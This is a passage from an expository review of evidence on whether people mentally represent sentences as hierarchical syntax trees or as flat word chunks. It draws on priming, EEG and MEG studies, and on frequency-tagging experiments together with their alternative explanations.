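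Their 2026 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *Evidence for the representation of non-hierarchical structures in language*, includes experiments, eye tracking and an analysis of telephone conversations. The blog post *On Language Chunks* gives the total sample as 497 people in four studies, whose plans the researchers had registered in advance. According to SciTechDaily's *Have We Been Wrong About Language for 70 Years?* (2026), they again found that a word-class string is easier to process the second time. Nielsen says there that traditional grammar rules can't capture all our mental representations of language structure. Christiansen goes further and suggests that a flatter structure might account for language use in general.

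### Why priming doesn't rule out trees

The evidence supports Nielsen's claim much better than Christiansen's. Evidence that people learn some patterns across phrase boundaries doesn't show that they don't represent phrases. Readers may keep track of both phrases and the patterns that cross them.

The priming could even come from syntactic trees. A reader who sees *in a short* may start a prepositional phrase with an unfinished noun phrase inside it, and *of the best* would then need the same unfinished structure. Nielsen and Christiansen consider this explanation in the 2023 paper and reply that a partial string would activate many possible trees, so priming should not be specific to one construction. That reply is not decisive, because the strings in each pair begin with the same unfinished structure, however the sentence continues.

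Word-class strings also can't explain every kind of priming. In *the friend of the doctor who lives in Rome*, either the friend or the doctor may live in Rome. Both readings have the same word classes, but *who lives in Rome* attaches to a different noun in each. Nielsen and Christiansen cite a 2003 experiment by Scheepers, who found that reading one kind of attachment primes the same kind later. They add that this result is also hard to explain with ordinary phrase-structure rules.

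The contraction *gonna* shows how word strings and sentence structure can interact. In *Are Trees Real?*, an episode of the podcast Because Language, Christiansen discusses how frequent use has turned *going to* into *gonna*, although the two words belong to different constituents. But people don't say *I'm gonna the store*, even though they say *I'm gonna go to the store*. Both full sentences begin with *I'm going to*, so those words alone can't determine whether the contraction is possible. It depends on whether *to* introduces a verb or a place. Christiansen also says that trees are useful for describing sentences and that linguists shouldn't throw them away, but he questions whether people have them in their heads.

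Coopmans, De Hoop and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchy in language interpretation*, tested whether people use hierarchy to understand phrases like *second blue ball*. Suppose a row contains a red ball, a blue ball, a green ball and another blue ball. On a purely linear reading, the phrase means the ball that is both second in the row and blue. On a hierarchical reading, *second* applies to *blue ball* as a unit, so the phrase means the last ball, which is the second blue one. People chose the hierarchical reading.

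A neural network could learn this behaviour too, but when its training included examples that fitted both readings, it strongly favoured the linear one. This is good evidence that people group the words when they interpret such phrases, but not evidence against chunks like *in the middle of the*, which may help people recognise and produce words while the grouping determines what the words mean.

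### Grammar and word sequences in brain recordings

Brennan and Hale (2019) extended the comparison between grammars and sequence models to EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They analysed recordings from 33 people who listened to the first chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. An n-gram model, a recurrent network and a grammar that builds phrases each predicted every word's part of speech. Surprisal from the grammar helped predict the brain signal even when the analysis included surprisal from both sequence models.

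The sequence models also had effects, so the result does not show that phrases replace word-to-word statistics. It differs from the early Dundee Corpus result, where a grammar added nothing once the regression included a recurrent network. Brain signals may reflect differences that do not appear in reading times, or the networks may have differed in quality. As with the reading studies that used word classes, a stronger test would include surprisal from a good neural language model with access to the words themselves. The grammar's success is also compatible with Levy's theory, because surprisal from a grammar is still a measure of prediction.

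Other researchers have looked more directly for syntax trees in brain activity. A 2026 conference abstract, *TREE-LIKE NEURAL CODES FOR SYNTAX IN THE HUMAN BRAIN*, reports partial evidence that the brain represents them. The effect appeared for dependency trees, which link each word directly to the word it depends on, but not for constituent trees. Liu and colleagues treat the two kinds as largely interchangeable for their purposes, because a constituent usually corresponds to a cluster of linked words, but the choice would matter if brain activity matched only one of them.

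### Rhythms at the rate of phrases

Nai Ding, also an author of the deletion study, and colleagues (2016) found brain activity that appeared to follow phrases even when nothing in the sound marked them. They used MEG, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, while Chinese speakers listened to a steady stream of four syllables per second. Every two syllables formed a phrase, and every two phrases formed a sentence. The listeners' brain activity had peaks at the rates of the syllables (four per second), the phrases (two) and the sentences (one). English speakers who knew no Chinese showed only the syllable rhythm, so the phrase and sentence rhythms did not come from the sound.

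The method is called frequency tagging because each level of structure has its own frequency. Transition probabilities between words might explain the rhythms instead, since they tend to drop at the end of a phrase. Ding and colleagues therefore also used artificial sentences in which the transition probability was the same within and between sentences. Listeners who had learned how the sentences were built still showed a rhythm at the sentence rate, which changes in transition probability can't have produced.

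Frank and Yang (2018) proposed another explanation that does not rely on phrases. They represented each word as a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which it usually occurs, and fed these lists in one after another at the rate of the speech. Their model never combined words, but it still reproduced the peaks at the phrase and sentence rates because the materials repeated the same kinds of words in the same order.

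Simple arithmetic shows why. Take sentences with the pattern of *New plans gave hope*, at four words per second, and let x₁ to x₄ be the values of some property at the four words. If the values repeat in every sentence, the strength of the rhythm at each rate is

once per second: √((x₁ − x₃)² + (x₂ − x₄)²)

twice per second: |x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄|

The next table applies this to four properties. The surprisals are invented, and the last row gives the number of multi-word phrases or sentences that end at each word.

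| Property | *New* | *plans* | *gave* | *hope* | Once per second | Twice per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a noun? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Is it a verb? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bigram surprisal (bits) | 12 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Constituents completed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The rows use different units, so their numbers can be compared only by whether they are zero. A brain that responded only to verbs would produce both rhythms, as would one that responded to bigram surprisal or to completed phrases. A peak at the phrase rate therefore can't show which of these the brain is following. The artificial sentences don't settle this either. Their transition probabilities were constant, but the words in a given position always came from the same small set, so the words' properties could still repeat from one sentence to the next.

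### Can later controls separate phrases from word properties?

A later EEG experiment repeated word classes with and without two-word phrases. Some listeners heard adjectives alternating with nouns, which formed phrases, as in *cold food loud room*. Others heard adjectives alternating with verbs, which did not, as in *rough give ill tell*. Word classes repeated every two words in both cases, but a rhythm at the two-word rate appeared only when there were phrases, so repeating word classes is not enough to produce it.

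But word-to-word probability could also explain the result, because this experiment controlled for word classes and not for transition probability. *Food* is fairly likely after *cold*, while *loud* is unlikely after *food*, so transition probability rises and falls once per phrase. In *rough give ill tell*, every pair is unlikely, so there is no such rhythm. The artificial sentences of Ding and colleagues did control for transition probability, but not for word properties. A convincing experiment would have to control for both.

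Jin, Lu and Ding (2020) had listeners group words with similar meanings in one task and words with different meanings in another. The listeners' brain activity followed the groups that each task required, which is hard to explain if it only reflects properties of individual words. Without such a task, brain activity hardly tracked groups of similar words, but it still tracked ordinary sentences. This supports the view that listeners actively form groups, though the groups in the tasks were not grammatical phrases and contained no smaller phrases.

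By contrast, a Russian experiment favours an explanation based on word properties. Kalenkovich, Shestakova and Kazanina (2022) changed the grammatical structure of sentences by altering a single word ending. Almost everything else stayed the same, so Frank and Yang's model predicted the same brain rhythms for both structures, while the hierarchical account predicted different ones. The MEG recordings showed no difference, but a null result could also mean that the method was not sensitive enough to detect one.

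Given these experiments, the phrase-rate rhythm is modest evidence that the brain groups words into phrases and weak evidence that it builds syntactic trees. Even if the rhythm reflects grouping, the brain might be forming a flat sequence of chunks. A sentence made of two phrases has a hierarchy of only two levels, and a listener could track each level separately without working out how the phrases relate to each other.

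### When a surprising word delays structure

Slaats, Meyer and Martin (2024) studied statistics and structure together in MEG recordings from 24 Dutch speakers who listened to 49 minutes of fairy tales. They calculated each word's surprisal and the number of constituents it completed. In *The keys to the cabinet*, for instance, *cabinet* completes three constituents: *the cabinet*, *to the cabinet* and the whole phrase.

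Their statistical model treated the brain signal as a sum of responses that begin at each word and unfold over time. Surprisal and the number of completed constituents both helped explain slow brain activity, below four cycles per second. Because the structural measure was not itself a probability, this result provides evidence that many earlier comparisons lack. Ordinary stories also lack the regular pattern of word classes that complicates frequency tagging.

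Slaats and colleagues then compared the brain's response to structure at words with high and low surprisal. The response came 150 to 190 milliseconds later at high-surprisal words. They found that neither differences in word duration nor the response to the word itself explained the delay. They suggest that the brain uses probabilities to work out the structure, which takes longer when a word is unexpected.

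This is the clearest evidence in this section that statistics and structure interact, because surprisal changed the timing of a response to phrases instead of just adding a separate effect. The count of completed constituents should not have been needed to explain the response if the brain used surprisal alone. A surprising word also should not have delayed the response if the brain built phrases without using probabilities. However, the delay could also come from a partly serial process, in which the brain has to recognise an unexpected word before attaching it to a phrase, even if probability doesn't guide the attachment.

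Words with high surprisal tend to be rarer and to occupy different positions in the sentence, so the two groups may differ in ways that a count of completed phrases doesn't measure. As in the reading studies, some of the effect of structure could come from expectations that the model didn't capture.

At about 4 milliseconds per bit, even ten extra bits of surprisal would slow self-paced reading by only 40 milliseconds, far less than the delay in the brain's response to structure. Listening and reading may differ in this respect, but the comparison suggests that readers often move on before they have finished fitting a word into its phrase. That would help explain why difficulty spills over onto the next words, and why readers of garden-path sentences often look back after reaching the word that reveals the mistake.

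Sentence structure and experience with a language may also affect how the brain processes speech sounds, which are units smaller than words. Tezcan, Ten Oever and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic structure and language familiarity sharpen phoneme encoding in the brain*, used MEG to study native speakers of Dutch, Mandarin Chinese and Turkish. They found that the brain encodes speech sounds more strongly during sentence comprehension, and that familiarity with the language also strengthens this encoding.
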